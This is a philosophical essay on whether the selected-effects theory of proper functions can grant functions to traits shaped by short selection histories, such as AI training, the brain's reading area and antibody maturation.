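# Generalized selected-effects theories and whether AI training is long enough to create functions

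## What a proper function is and why a short history seems to rule it out

In the philosophy of biology, the proper function of a trait is what the trait is supposed to do. The heart's proper function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a beating sound, but the sound is a side effect, since hearts are not there to make it. A heart in cardiac arrest malfunctions because it cannot pump, which is still its proper function. The philosopher Justin Garson used the heart to draw these contrasts in 2024, and he holds that a theory of proper functions has to make sense of them.

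Many philosophers define a trait's proper function by looking at its past. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's proper function is the past effect for which selection favoured it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, call this the most widely accepted theory of its family, although they want to replace it. The traditional version confines functions to things that reproduce. Garson's generalized version also allows selection within a single lifetime to create functions, for instance among nerve connections, which do not reproduce. If Garson is right, training an artificial neural network might create functions too, since training also strengthens some ways of responding at the expense of others. An obvious reason for doubt is that training takes only weeks or months, whereas Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary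 Biology*, put the history of light-sensitive organs among our ancestors at half a billion years or more.

Appealing to history explains how a thing can have a function it cannot perform. Millikan (1989) points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a diseased heart may be incapable of pumping, yet pumping is clearly still its biological purpose. This is a problem for the view that the heart's function is whatever it now does for the body. If functions depend on past selection instead, the heart can still be for pumping even when its present condition prevents it from doing so. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, properties that a thing has because of how it came about.

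Millikan accepts an odd consequence of this. If scattered molecules came together by accident and formed an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its proper function, because the heart would have no history. García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a more realistic case, a useful trait that has only just appeared by mutation. It has no history of selection either, and they ask whether it would count as functional under the theory only in the next generation. The theory therefore requires some history, but it is much less clear how much.

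### How an effect can explain its own cause

The leading hypothesis is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This sounds backwards as a causal explanation, since a stripe has to exist before it can deter anything.

Ayala, a biologist, answered in 1970 that a trait's contribution to reproduction explains why it exists. For example, flies bothered striped zebras less than unstriped ones, and partly for that reason the striped zebras left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. Today's zebras therefore have stripes partly because earlier stripes deterred flies. This explains stripes by what they do, without requiring any cause to come after its effect. The same reasoning separates functions from lucky accidents. Ayala noted that a peacock's plumage pleases people, but this is not part of its function, because pleasing people did not help peacocks reproduce.

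The philosopher Larry Wright tried for something broader. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article of 1973 with reorienting the whole debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the formula that Wright had reached by 1976. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

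The formula does not refer to selection. Wright wanted it to cover both tools and organs, and to fit what either a creationist or a Darwinian biologist would mean by "function."

Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with a counterexample, which Garson (2012) retells in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*. A hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas, and the leak persists because the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to fix the hose. Knocking out scientists is both a consequence of the leak and the reason the leak is still there, so Wright's formula makes it the leak's function, which is absurd. Garson gives other cases like this. Obesity contributes to a sedentary life, which contributes to obesity, and a stick caught against a rock in a stream may stay there because of the backwash it creates. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified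 pole and the current prevents him from letting go. He now requires the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect.

Karen Neander in 1983 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 arrived independently at a different repair. A trait's function, they held, is the effect for which selection favoured it, and selection needs something to choose between. The gas keeps the leak going, but it does not make this leak win out over some other variant. Nor does obesity persist because it beat a rival trait at producing sedentary habits. These are loops in which a thing sustains itself, and Neander's and Millikan's requirement excludes them. (Whether this counts as repairing Wright is a touchy matter. Godfrey-Smith treats much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. Millikan, in a footnote, denies that her analysis and Wright's overlap at all.)

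Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, sets three conditions for a trait to have been selected over a rival. The trait must be hereditary. It must have varied among organisms that faced the same environment. And its bearers must have been fitter than the bearers of the variants, at least partly because of the effect in question. Buller explains the shared environment with a chair. If I lift a chair and you fail to lift an identical one that is bolted to the floor, we can't conclude that I am stronger. The effect must also have contributed to the greater fitness, not just accompanied it. A polar bear's warm coat is also heavy, but bears with such coats did well because the coats were warm, not because they were heavy, so the coat's function is to keep the bear warm.

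Buller calls this the strong theory and prefers a weaker one, which does not require a trait to have been selected over alternatives. Suppose a hereditary trait helps produce sperm or eggs, and by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative to it. The trait has no function under the strong theory, because it was never selected over anything. It does have one under Buller's weak theory, because it helped its bearers' ancestors reproduce and so contributed to its own reproduction.

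Millikan's own definition has a further part that matters for machines. Very roughly, a thing can get a proper function in either of two ways. It has F as a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and exists because they did F. It has F as a derived proper function if it was produced by a device that itself has F as a proper function and normally gets F done by producing things of this sort. Brand-new things can have derived functions. Millikan points out that a can opener built on an untried principle is still a can opener, even if it never opens a can.

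Two other kinds of theory don't require selection. Causal-role theories, which go back to Robert Cummins, identify a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) describes organizational theories as basing functions on a feedback loop in which a trait's past effects help keep the trait in existence. The worry about short training arises only for someone who thinks that functions depend on a history of selection, so the cases that follow test that view using its own assumptions.

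### What training does to a network

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple computing units, together with numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the others. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. Training usually changes only the weights.

The usual method is gradient descent. The training program gives the network an input, compares the output with the one it wants, and expresses the difference as a single number, the error. It then computes, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would alter the error. That quantity is the slope of the error with respect to the weight. Finally it adjusts all the weights at once by the rule

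new weight = old weight − (step size × slope).

The rule moves each weight in the direction that would reduce the error. The program repeats this many times with fresh inputs.

Language models go through this first in pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text from a large collection and has to predict what comes next. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* — a 2025 paper — 

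describes the output as a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The network produces an answer, something scores it, and the program shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgments of answers. In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning differs deeply from learning from supplied answers, in that it is sensitive to the later effects of outputs and produces agents.

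Butlin holds that histories of learning or selection ground functions, and that functions help to ground the norms that apply to desires and other mental states. If a goal a model acquired in training has a proper function, there is a fact about what the goal is supposed to do, and a model that goes wrong may be malfunctioning as well as failing to do what its makers wanted.

### The timescale objection

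The doubt about time can now take the form of an argument.

1. A state of a network has a direct proper function only if selection favoured states of its kind for some effect they had.
2. Selection creates functions only over a long history.
3. The training of a network is short.
4. So training gives a network's states no direct proper functions.

The argument concerns only direct functions. If a network's states have derived functions, which come from the purposes of the people or devices that produced them, they could have them from the first day, as a new can opener does. Premise 1 is the selected-effects theory, and premise 3 is true if we measure in years, so the main question is whether premise 2 is true.

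It is hard to find anyone who has made this argument in print, but several philosophers have assumed a claim related to premise 2. Garson lists philosophers, from Elliott Sober in 1984 to Tim Lewens in 2007, who assumed that only natural selection over an evolutionary time scale produces functions. Their assumption was about organisms, and it didn't include a minimum length of time. Paul Griffiths came closer to giving one. As García-Valdecasas and Deacon report his account, to have a function a trait must have contributed to its own prevalence during the last "evolutionary significant time period", a period long enough for the trait to have begun to regress if it had been useless. That length depends on how fast useless traits decay, so it isn't a fixed number of years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows selection that does not span evolutionary time to ground the functions on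 which theories of mental content rely.

A related but different objection is that evolution has not shaped AI systems. Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that evolutionary forces do not shape artificial systems, and concludes that we cannot at present build systems intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that natural selection has not shaped AI to survive and reproduce, and that AI therefore lacks inherent values and any drive for power. Neither argues that training is too short, and Heylighen even describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error that underlies evolution.

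*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "etiological debunking" for arguments that use a language model's causal history against the claim that it has a mind. In some of these arguments, the objection is that the model lacks the required history, either because its history is of the wrong kind or because it is too short. To tell these objections apart, we can imagine the same training going on for a billion years. That would answer the objection that the history is too short, but not Deery's objection, which is about the kind of history.

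More training of the same sort would not answer two other doubts about training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens training to natural selection but says the crucial difference is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower error. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) grants that training has selected how models respond, but doubts that predicting text gives them functions directed at things in the world.

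The timescale objection is itself several objections, and someone who feels its pull may have any of four thoughts in mind.

The most literal is that training takes too few years. A few months seem negligible next to the half a billion years that eyes have existed. But Ayala's own article describes a case of natural selection that needs only hours of growth at each stage. An experimenter starts with a few bacteria of a strain that cannot grow without the amino acid histidine. In a few hours they multiply to two or three billion. About one cell in a hundred million is resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin by chance mutation, so twenty to thirty cells survive when the experimenter adds the drug. Within hours these have multiplied to several billion, all resistant. The experimenter then moves them to a plate that has streptomycin but no histidine. Mutants that can grow without histidine arise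 at a rate of about four in a hundred million, and about a hundred cells start to form colonies. Without selection, the chance of finding both mutations in one cell was about four in ten million billion. Ayala wanted to show how selection builds improbable combinations and was not discussing how long a function takes to arise. But anyone who thinks training takes too few years has to explain what this experiment lacked that a function requires.

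Perhaps, then, the problem is too few rounds of selection. A round is one cycle in which variants have effects and then last, multiply or disappear because of those effects. Ayala's bacteria went through two rounds, one with the drug and one without the histidine. A short history can still contain many rounds, since a fast process may go through many in a day while a slow-breeding species may go through only a few in a century. This version of the objection needs a minimum number of rounds and a reason for choosing that number. It also needs a definition of a round in training. Each update of the weights might count, but only if variants do better or worse in it.

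A separate objection is that training involves no parents and offspring. Millikan holds that a thing has a direct function only if it is a copy of earlier things. An update changes a network's weights without producing a new network, and no weight descends from another. If this means that the network's states lack direct functions, longer training would not give them any. Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary, and the generalized theory is meant to remove it. Millikan herself applies the requirement less narrowly than one might expect, since she counts learned behaviours among the things that have proper functions.

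The last version is that training involves no competing variants. Millikan wrote in 1993 that an effect counts as a function only if selection favoured the trait for it "as over against other traits". Gradient descent, as described above, adjusts a single set of weights rather than trying out many alternative networks and keeping the best. This version isn't about duration either, though someone might express it that way because a process without variants can look like selection that hasn't started yet.

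These last two versions are the hardest to satisfy together. Buller's weak theory requires heredity but not rivals, whereas Garson's generalized theory does not require heredity but does require rivals, in a population where some last longer than others. If a trained network had neither offspring nor rivals, we could find proper functions in it only if we dropped both requirements. Nothing would then exclude Boorse's hose, whose leak had no offspring or rivals and persisted because of what it did.

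## The brain's reading area, a function too new for evolution

A patch of cortex on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, towards the back, responds more strongly to written words than to faces, places or objects. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. Garson used it as one of his examples when he set out the generalized theory in 2012, because it seems to have a function that natural selection can't have given it. He notes that in English speakers it responds to words that obey English spelling rules, which nobody is born knowing.

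Patients who lost the use of the area are better evidence that it helps people read than its response to words alone. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) traces the debate back to Joseph Jules Dejerine, who in the 1890s reported on a patient who could still write but could no longer take in whole words and instead read letter by letter. The paper also describes a patient who had tissue including the area surgically removed. This patient had lasting trouble reading words aloud, especially longer ones, but was no slower at naming faces or pictures of objects.

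Electrical stimulation can produce a loss like this for a few seconds. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 38-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of her epileptic seizures. She read 96.3% of isolated words correctly without stimulation, but 58% while a weak current ran between two contacts at the edge of the area. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. When single letters flashed past at nearly two a second, she got only about a third of them right. During stimulation she could still read numbers, name pictures, write to dictation and tell spoken words from made-up ones.

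This result comes from one patient, and the clinic had seen few such cases in almost twenty years. The current also weakened the response to words at 11 of 32 other recording sites, so it disturbed a network rather than a single spot. Still, the result counts against the rival view that the area analyses visual shapes of every kind and seems specialized for words only because it interacts with language regions. If that view were right, the current should have impaired picture naming too.

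### Why natural selection did not make the area for reading

People invented writing about 5,000 years ago, and Ghuman and colleagues point out that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene concludes that the human brain cannot have evolved a mechanism dedicated to reading, because writing is too recent and too few people used it until the last century.

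The brain's reading area has no evolved function of recognising words because selection for reading has been missing, rather than because 5,000 years is too short. That is some two hundred human generations, and Ayala's bacteria needed only two rounds of selection. Most people's ancestors couldn't read, so for most of that time reading couldn't have helped them leave offspring. Garson adds that literacy doesn't seem to increase fitness even in people who can read. If so, another 5,000 years under the same conditions would not lead natural selection to favour the area for recognising words.

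Natural selection did influence the area's location and wiring. In five-year-olds who could not yet read, the patch that would become the reading area already had stronger connections to language regions than the neighbouring face-responsive patch did. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that these connections evolved for older tasks, such as matching a speaker's mouth movements to sounds and naming objects, and that reading practice then tunes them to print. Dehaene's "recycling" hypothesis similarly holds that reading takes over a circuit whose original function was close enough to what reading requires. On either account, evolution helps explain why the reading area develops in the same place in almost everyone, but not why the tissue there came to recognise written English.

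This is awkward for anyone who combines the selected-effects theory with the assumption that only natural selection creates functions. Recognising words would then not be a proper function of the area. It would be a lucky accident, like the nose holding up glasses, and damage that destroyed someone's reading would not stop the area from doing anything it was supposed to do. Neuroscientists don't talk about it that way. Some philosophers concluded that the selected-effects theory has little to offer neuroscience, and that a causal-role theory suits it better. Garson thinks they gave up too early, and he blames the assumption about natural selection rather than the theory.

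### Garson's solution and the parity argument

In 2012, Garson defined a trait's function as the activity that "historically contributed to its differential reproduction or its differential retention" within a biological population. Differential reproduction means that some variants leave more copies or offspring than others, and differential retention means that some last longer than others, without any copying. The traditional theory requires differential reproduction, but Garson wrote in 2016 that "differential retention is enough". In the definition he settled on in 2024, a population consists of individuals of one type whose use of shared resources affects one another's chances of lasting or reproducing.

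This matters for the brain because synapses, the connections between nerve cells, don't reproduce. But some last while others in the same population disappear, sometimes because of what the surviving ones do. If synapses in the reading area lasted because they helped a child recognise words, while competing synapses disappeared, then helping to recognise words is their function, and they acquired it during the child's life.

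Garson's argument for widening the theory in this way appeals to parity of reasoning. It runs roughly as follows.

1. We accept the traditional theory because it distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why traits exist, and allows traits to malfunction.
2. The generalized theory does all of this equally well.
3. It does so without requiring that things with functions be copies of earlier things.
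4. Nothing else justifies the copying requirement.
5. So anyone who accepts the traditional theory should accept the generalized one instead.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If a connection outlasted a rival because it carried useful visual information and the rival did not, then that effect explains why the connection is there, as with the zebra's stripes. This also rules out accidental effects as functions. An active reading area changes blood flow in a way that a brain scanner can detect, but no connection survived because of that. And since the function depends on the past, a connection that disease has ruined can still have it.

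Garson insists that he is not arguing from analogy. He does not say that selection among synapses creates functions because it resembles natural selection, and he takes no position on whether it is a kind of natural selection. Critics therefore can't refute his argument just by listing differences between the two. They have to find a difference that affects one of the three things we wanted from a theory of functions.

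Garson concedes that the fourth step could fail. A referee suggested that when evolutionary biologists call something a function, they may sometimes mean only that it evolved by natural selection. If so, the traditional theory would have support that the generalized theory lacks. Garson replies that the traditional theory's leading defenders, including Millikan and Neander, did not base their case on how biologists use the word, and that other philosophers deny that biologists use it this way. That seems a fair reply to those defenders, but the argument still gives no reason to accept the generalized theory to someone who never accepted the traditional one.

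Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, disputes the second step. Natural selection explains how a trait spread, but retention can't spread anything, because without reproduction a variant becomes more common only when the others disappear. A whole individual also lasts with nearly all its properties, so the individual's past effects explain why it still exists, not why it has one trait rather than another. Roloff concludes that functions acquired by retention are at best marginal cases.

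Roloff is right that the explanations differ, but I don't think parity requires them to be the same. Asking why a connection is still here when its rival is gone is a legitimate way of asking why something exists, and an effect of the connection answers that question. Roloff grants that such functions may have some explanatory power.

One factual weakness in Garson's case is that his theory gives the reading area a function only if selection took place there, and he claims only "some evidence" that it did. Learning could instead strengthen the connections a child uses, without any competition between them. Garson calls this neural construction and denies that it creates new functions by itself. In one model of reading, cells that respond to words outcompete cells that respond to faces in the left hemisphere as a child learns to read. But Ghuman and colleagues argue against that model, partly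 because the two areas already have different connections before the child can read. The reading area is therefore a clear example of a brain structure with a function too new for evolution, but a less clear example of selection within a lifetime.

### Millikan's solution and the new colour of a chameleon

Millikan can give the reading area a function without any of this. She asks us to imagine a chameleon on a surface unlike any that chameleons have met before. Its skin produces a new pattern, and the pattern hides it. Natural selection can't have favoured this pattern, since no chameleon ever had it. (The example assumes that chameleons change colour for camouflage. In fact they may also do it to signal to one another.)

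In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff describes a mechanism that rearranges pigment in an animal's skin. The mechanism has a direct proper function because selection favoured earlier mechanisms of its kind. That function is relational, because the mechanism is supposed to produce whatever colour matches the surface under the animal. When the animal is on a mottled green leaf, the mechanism is supposed to produce mottled green. Producing the matching colour helps hide the animal from predators, which is also a function of the mechanism. The mottled green pattern inherits this function, so hiding the animal is the pattern's derived proper function.

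The pattern inherits only the functions that the mechanism performs by means of it, and only if the mechanism made it in roughly the normal way. The word "roughly" allows for defective products. A false belief does not come about in quite the way true beliefs do, but Millikan wants to say that it is still a belief and still has a belief's function.

A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is. The mechanism that produces the dance has the function of sending other bees to the nectar. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the derived function of making them fly southeast, even if no bee has ever danced in exactly this way before.

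The reading area would get its function in a similar way. Human learning mechanisms evolved because they adapted our ancestors to whatever surroundings they grew up in. In a child surrounded by print, such a mechanism produces a structure that recognises words, and this structure inherits the mechanism's function of adapting the child to those surroundings.

### Garson's complaints and two replies

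Garson accepts that derived functions exist and says that the two accounts in some sense complement each other. But he objects to relying on derived functions here for two reasons.

He thinks Millikan uses two processes where one would be enough. In his theory, a thing gets a direct function by being selected, whereas in hers it can also inherit a function from a mechanism that was selected. He later added that she needs the second process only because she had excluded, without good reason, things that don't reproduce.

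Garson's other complaint is that we often couldn't tell which mechanism confers the function. The reading area could equally come from a mechanism for recognising visual shapes, one for facilitating communication, or one for tracking correlations in the environment. He does not see how a researcher would rule any of these out, or why anyone should have to.

Roloff defends derived functions mainly against the complaint about two processes. He argues that they are redescriptions of direct functions and add nothing to the theory. If the skin mechanism is supposed to match its background, and the background is green, there is no further fact about whether it's supposed to produce green. The same selection history explains both the mechanism's function and the pattern's. Garson couldn't avoid derived functions by dropping the copying requirement, either. If selection among synapses can give something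 a direct function, it could give something the function of matching or tracking, and that thing's products would then have derived functions.

This argument persuades me that any selected-effects theory will contain derived functions, so I don't think Millikan invented them to rescue hers. It doesn't justify the copying requirement, and Roloff says explicitly that nothing in the paper is a reason to reject functions acquired by retention.

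The complaint about identifying the mechanism is harder to dismiss, because different mechanisms would pass on different functions. A mechanism for communication would give the reading area a function in communication, while a mechanism for tracking correlations might not. Research on the area's earlier connections is of limited help, because it shows what learning had to work with, while Millikan's definition depends on what the learning mechanism was for. But Garson's theory is similarly hard to apply. We would need to know which connections competed as the child learned to read and which of their effects decided the outcome, and nobody has followed that in a child's brain.

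Conley (2020), reviewing Garson's 2019 book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* under the same title, argues more generally that natural selection produced the mechanisms behind learning and neural selection, so the traditional theory can account indirectly for many of the cases that are supposed to favour Garson's. Garson dismisses this as an epicycle, a complication needed only to fix a problem created by the copying requirement. Conley replies that the requirement might be useful. Without it, Garson needs the notion of a population to avoid giving functions to rocks that merely outlast other rocks. If the best account of a population mentions reproduction, Garson's simpler theory will lose its advantage.

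### New things to think about

The dispute also bears on the question of what a brain can represent. According to teleosemantics, what a mental state is about depends on its proper function. This works well enough for an owl's perception of a vole, since voles mattered to the owl's ancestors, but it seems to fail for our thoughts about microwave ovens and television celebrities, which are too recent to have mattered to our ancestors.

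Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, try to solve this with selection among synapses. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it eats a red thing and nothing when it tries a blue thing, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat. Eating succeeds only if something edible is there, so on the usual version of teleosemantics, activity in that connection represents something edible. On Karen Neander's version it represents something red, but on both versions the rat has a representation that it did not inherit.

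The example is deliberately simple, but they argue that it scales up. If experience strengthens one group of connections over another, the group can count as a unit with its own function. They need a step like this to explain anything as large as a reading area. For concepts, they borrow an idea from Millikan. Suppose someone's way of recognising a substance lumps cotton candy together with fibreglass insulation. He tastes one and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tastes the other and judges that it isn't. The contradiction leads him to abandon or refine this way of recognising the stuff. Ways of recognising things that don't produce contradictions are the ones that last.

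Not all learning fits this pattern. When a dog learns that a bell comes before food, the connection forms because two groups of neurons were active together, not because it did anything useful. Garson and Papineau still want to say that the connection represents the fact that food follows the bell, so they use Millikan's idea of a derived function. The connection inherits its function from a mechanism that evolved to register whatever regularities an animal meets.

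They accept derived functions for the dog, so they have to explain why the rat needs anything more. "Perhaps this is not an issue worth fighting over," they write. Every familiar mechanism of selection within a lifetime is also a product of evolution, so both theories assign the same functions to what that mechanism produces. They look to drug addiction for a case in which the theories give different results.

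In 2019, Garson doubted that derived functions could extend very far. A bee can send a new message only by varying the few elements of its dance, and no such variation will produce a thought about communism. Roloff answers that this limit is specific to bees. A human mechanism for forming concepts could have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across. Someone who came across democracy would then form a concept whose function is to gather information about democracy. This would remove the limit, but it assumes that we have a mechanism with such an open-ended function, which Roloff calls plausible but does not try to show.

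### What each solution needs

The timescale objection's second premise was that selection creates functions only over a long history. Whether the reading area refutes this premise depends on which of these functions it has. If it has a direct function that it acquired while a child learned to read, the premise is false, because a few years were enough. If its function is only derived, the example does not refute the premise, because the selection behind the function would be the long evolution of the brain's capacity to learn, even though the area itself is new.

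On Garson's theory, the area has a direct function only if a process of selection took place within the reader's lifetime. Connections, or groups of connections, must have affected one another's chances of lasting, and some must have lasted because of what they did when the child read. Practice that only strengthened the connections in use would not be enough.

Under Millikan's solution, the reading area has a derived function if the mechanism that made it already has a function, normally performs that function by making things of this sort, and made the area in roughly the normal way. The area has its derived function as soon as it exists, whether or not it ever had a rival.

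## Antibodies selected within days

An antibody is a protein that binds a particular foreign substance, called its antigen, such as part of a virus. Within weeks of an infection or a vaccination, an animal can make antibodies that bind the antigen far more tightly than its first ones did. This happens by selection. The white blood cells that make antibodies, called B cells, tend to multiply more if their antibodies bind better, and their descendants inherit those antibodies with small changes. Selection certainly shapes antibodies, though it is uncertain whether it shaped the brain's reading area. As late as the 1950s, the leading theories of antibodies did not involve selection.

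### Instruction or selection

The chemists Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed in 1930 that the antigen is a template for the antibody. Immunopaedia's *The Instruction Theories* quotes their idea that the antigen "instructed the cell what antibody it has to form". In Linus Pauling's version, the antigen enters a cell, and part of a new antibody's protein chain folds against it, much as plaster sets in a mould. The geneticist Lederberg (1959), in *Genes and Antibodies*, called such theories instructive, because the antigen supplies information about which antibody to make.

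If the template theory had been right, no selection during the animal's life would have favoured one antibody over another. An antibody could then have had only a derived function, like the new colour of Millikan's chameleon.

In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), the immunologist Niels Jerne reversed the earlier explanation. He proposed that the body makes antibody-like proteins in an enormous variety of shapes before any antigen arrives, and that the antigen then attaches to the few that happen to fit and carries them to cells that can make more of them.

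In Jerne's theory, cells still copied a protein that came from outside. The Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that selection acts on the cells themselves. In a recollection published by WEHI, the Melbourne institute where he worked, Burnet explains that Jerne's theory "would make real sense" if each cell made its own type of antibody for genetic reasons. The cell would need a receptor of the same shape on its surface, and contact with a matching antigen would make it multiply. Burnet published this theory in 1957 and expanded it into a book in 1959. He called it clonal selection, because a clone is all the descendants of one cell.

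In his Nobel lecture, *Immunological recognition of self*, Burnet (1960) compared the process to a computer that produces ten million random four-letter combinations. English speakers delete every English word, and the computer stores the rest. It can then recognise a foreign "word" that nobody has shown it. The deleted words correspond to the body's own substances, since cells that react to those have to be eliminated or blocked early in life.

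### What decided the matter

Burnet saw that selective and instructive theories could be hard to tell apart, because they predict much the same results if each cell can make a great many kinds of antibody. If a cell can make only one or two kinds, the cells that respond to an antigen must have suited it before it arrived.

Burnet's young colleague Gus Nossal therefore looked for cells that made two antibodies at once. According to WEHI, he told Burnet that he couldn't prove the theory but had "a natty way of disproving it". He and Lederberg immunised rats against two strains of *Salmonella*, then tested whether a single cell's antibodies could stop both strains from swimming. They found cells that stopped one strain or the other, but none that stopped both. WEHI presents this as the proof of Burnet's theory, but Lederberg was more cautious in 1959. Two other researchers had found some cells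 in rabbits that made antibodies against two viruses, and Lederberg thought it was not yet possible to choose between the theories.

Protein chemistry allowed a more direct test of the template theory. If an antibody gets its shape by folding against the antigen, an unfolded antibody should regain its ability to bind only when the antigen is present. Edgar Haber unfolded an antibody in 1964 and found that it recovered without the antigen. Whitney and Tanford (1965), in *Recovery of Specific Activity after Complete Unfolding and Reduction of an Antibody*, got the same result with fragments of rabbit antibody against DNP, a small chemical group. They unfolded the fragments completely, broke the bonds that hold them in shape, and let them refold without DNP. The fragments that stayed in solution regained 14 to 24% of their original activity. If the bonds had formed again at random, only about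 one molecule in 1,575 would have returned to its original form. The order of the amino acids in the chain must therefore determine what the antibody binds.

They also let fragments of ordinary blood globulin, the class of protein that includes antibodies, refold in a hundredfold excess of the antigen. According to the template theory, the fragments should have moulded themselves to the antigen, but they gained no detectable ability to bind it.

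Lederberg had already relayed an objection to the idea that the antigen dictates the order of the amino acids, which a defender of instruction could still hold. Antigens are chemically very diverse, and most could hardly carry instructions for a sequence. A 1969 experiment, described in Biology Pages' *Clonal Selection*, then showed that the cells able to make a given antibody exist before the antigen arrives. Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt mixed spleen cells with a highly radioactive bacterial protein. The cells then made almost no antibody against that protein but responded normally to the corresponding protein from another strain. The same protein without the radioactivity did no damage. The radioactive protein had evidently bound to cells that already had receptors for it, and disabled them. If any cell could be instructed to make any antibody, losing those few would hardly have mattered.

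### From the first match to a better one

A B cell assembles its antibody genes by randomly joining segments of DNA. It then carries about 100,000 identical copies of its receptor, according to Jerne's Nobel lecture. When an antigen fits the receptor and the cell gets the right stimulation, it divides and matures, and its descendants eventually secrete about 2,000 antibodies a second. These antibodies have the same binding site as the original receptor, or a similar one.

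Some of the descendants then undergo affinity maturation in germinal centres, which are clusters of rapidly dividing B cells in organs such as the lymph nodes. In the germinal centre's dark zone, the cells divide and their antibody genes mutate. They then move to the light zone, where they use their receptors to take up antigen and present it to helper T cells. Helper T cells are scarce, and the B cells that bind antigen better tend to get more help. These return to the dark zone to divide and mutate again, while many of the others die. One trip through both zones is a round of selection.

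Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, give the standard estimate of the mutation rate as one per 1,000 bases per cell division. The DNA that codes for the variable parts of an antibody is about 700 bases long, so a new cell has on average 0.7 new mutations there. B cells took 8.7 hours to divide under constant stimulation in a dish. In mice they divided more slowly, 3.9 times between the seventh and tenth days after immunisation, or about once every 18 hours. This is partly because cells in the light zone mostly rest while they compete for help. Since a cell typically divides about twice on each visit to the dark zone, three days is enough for roughly two rounds.

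The gain in binding is known in unusual detail for one antibody. In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2025) gave mice B cells that all had the same antibody against a chicken protein, then examined 119 germinal centres. They also measured the effects of almost every possible single amino acid change to the antibody. Of these changes, 3.6% made it bind at least twice as tightly, while 35.6% at least halved either its binding or its amount on the cell surface.

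Immunologists measure tightness by the concentration of antigen at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a smaller number means tighter binding. For the original antibody, this was about 40 nanomolar (nM). By day 15 the median cell had five mutations, and binding in a typical germinal centre was about seven times tighter. By day 20 the median cell had seven mutations, and binding was about ten times tighter. Binding improved in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same family trees with mutation but no selection for binding, binding became about three times weaker by day 15 and five times weaker by day 20. The improvement must therefore be due to selection.

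Longer maturation can produce much larger improvements. One matured version of this antibody had a value of 0.062 nM, about 650 times better than the original. *Resolving the cellular profile of germinal center-analogous microstructures in zebrafish* puts the usual upper limit at a thousandfold improvement.

### One lineage through two rounds

As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 cells with the original antibody enter the dark zone and each divides twice, producing 400. For simplicity, suppose also that mutation happens once, after the second division. At 0.7 mutations per cell, the 400 cells have about 280 new mutations. DeWitt and colleagues found that, of the amino acid changes possible with a single mutation, 4.3% at least double the binding and 31.4% are harmful. If we ignore mutations that leave the protein unchanged, about 12 cells have improved and 88 have got worse.

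One of the 12 improved cells has a value of 12.6 nM, a little over three times better than the original 40 nM. Suppose all 12 get help in the light zone and return. Two more divisions turn them into 48 cells with about 34 new mutations, of which one or two should be improvements. If one of these occurs in a descendant of the 12.6 nM cell and lowers the value by the same factor, the new value is 4 nM, ten times better than the original.

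The share of a cell's receptors with antigen on them is

share = antigen concentration ÷ (antigen concentration + the cell's value).

In a solution with 4 nM of antigen, the original cell would have antigen on 9% of its receptors, the first improved cell on 24%, and the second on 50%. If each cell had 100,000 receptors, about 9,000, 24,000 and 50,000 of them would have antigen bound. The real numbers would differ in a germinal centre, where the antigen is on the surface of other cells. The second improved cell exists partly because its ancestor's receptors bound the antigen better than rival receptors did. The whole history took four divisions, or about three days.

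Real selection is less reliable than this. Sometimes the descendants of one cell take over most of a germinal centre. DeWitt and colleagues found that the cells that started the largest takeovers were better binders than average, but their average rank was only around the 65th percentile. Webb and Linterman (2026), in *Highlights of 2025*, describe evidence that weak binders can benefit from T-cell help that stronger binders attract. A lineage may therefore survive two rounds mostly by luck. If so, its survival does not show that its receptors were selected for binding, although the improvement across so many germinal centres shows that binding often determined which cells survived.

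### How a good antibody survives its own success

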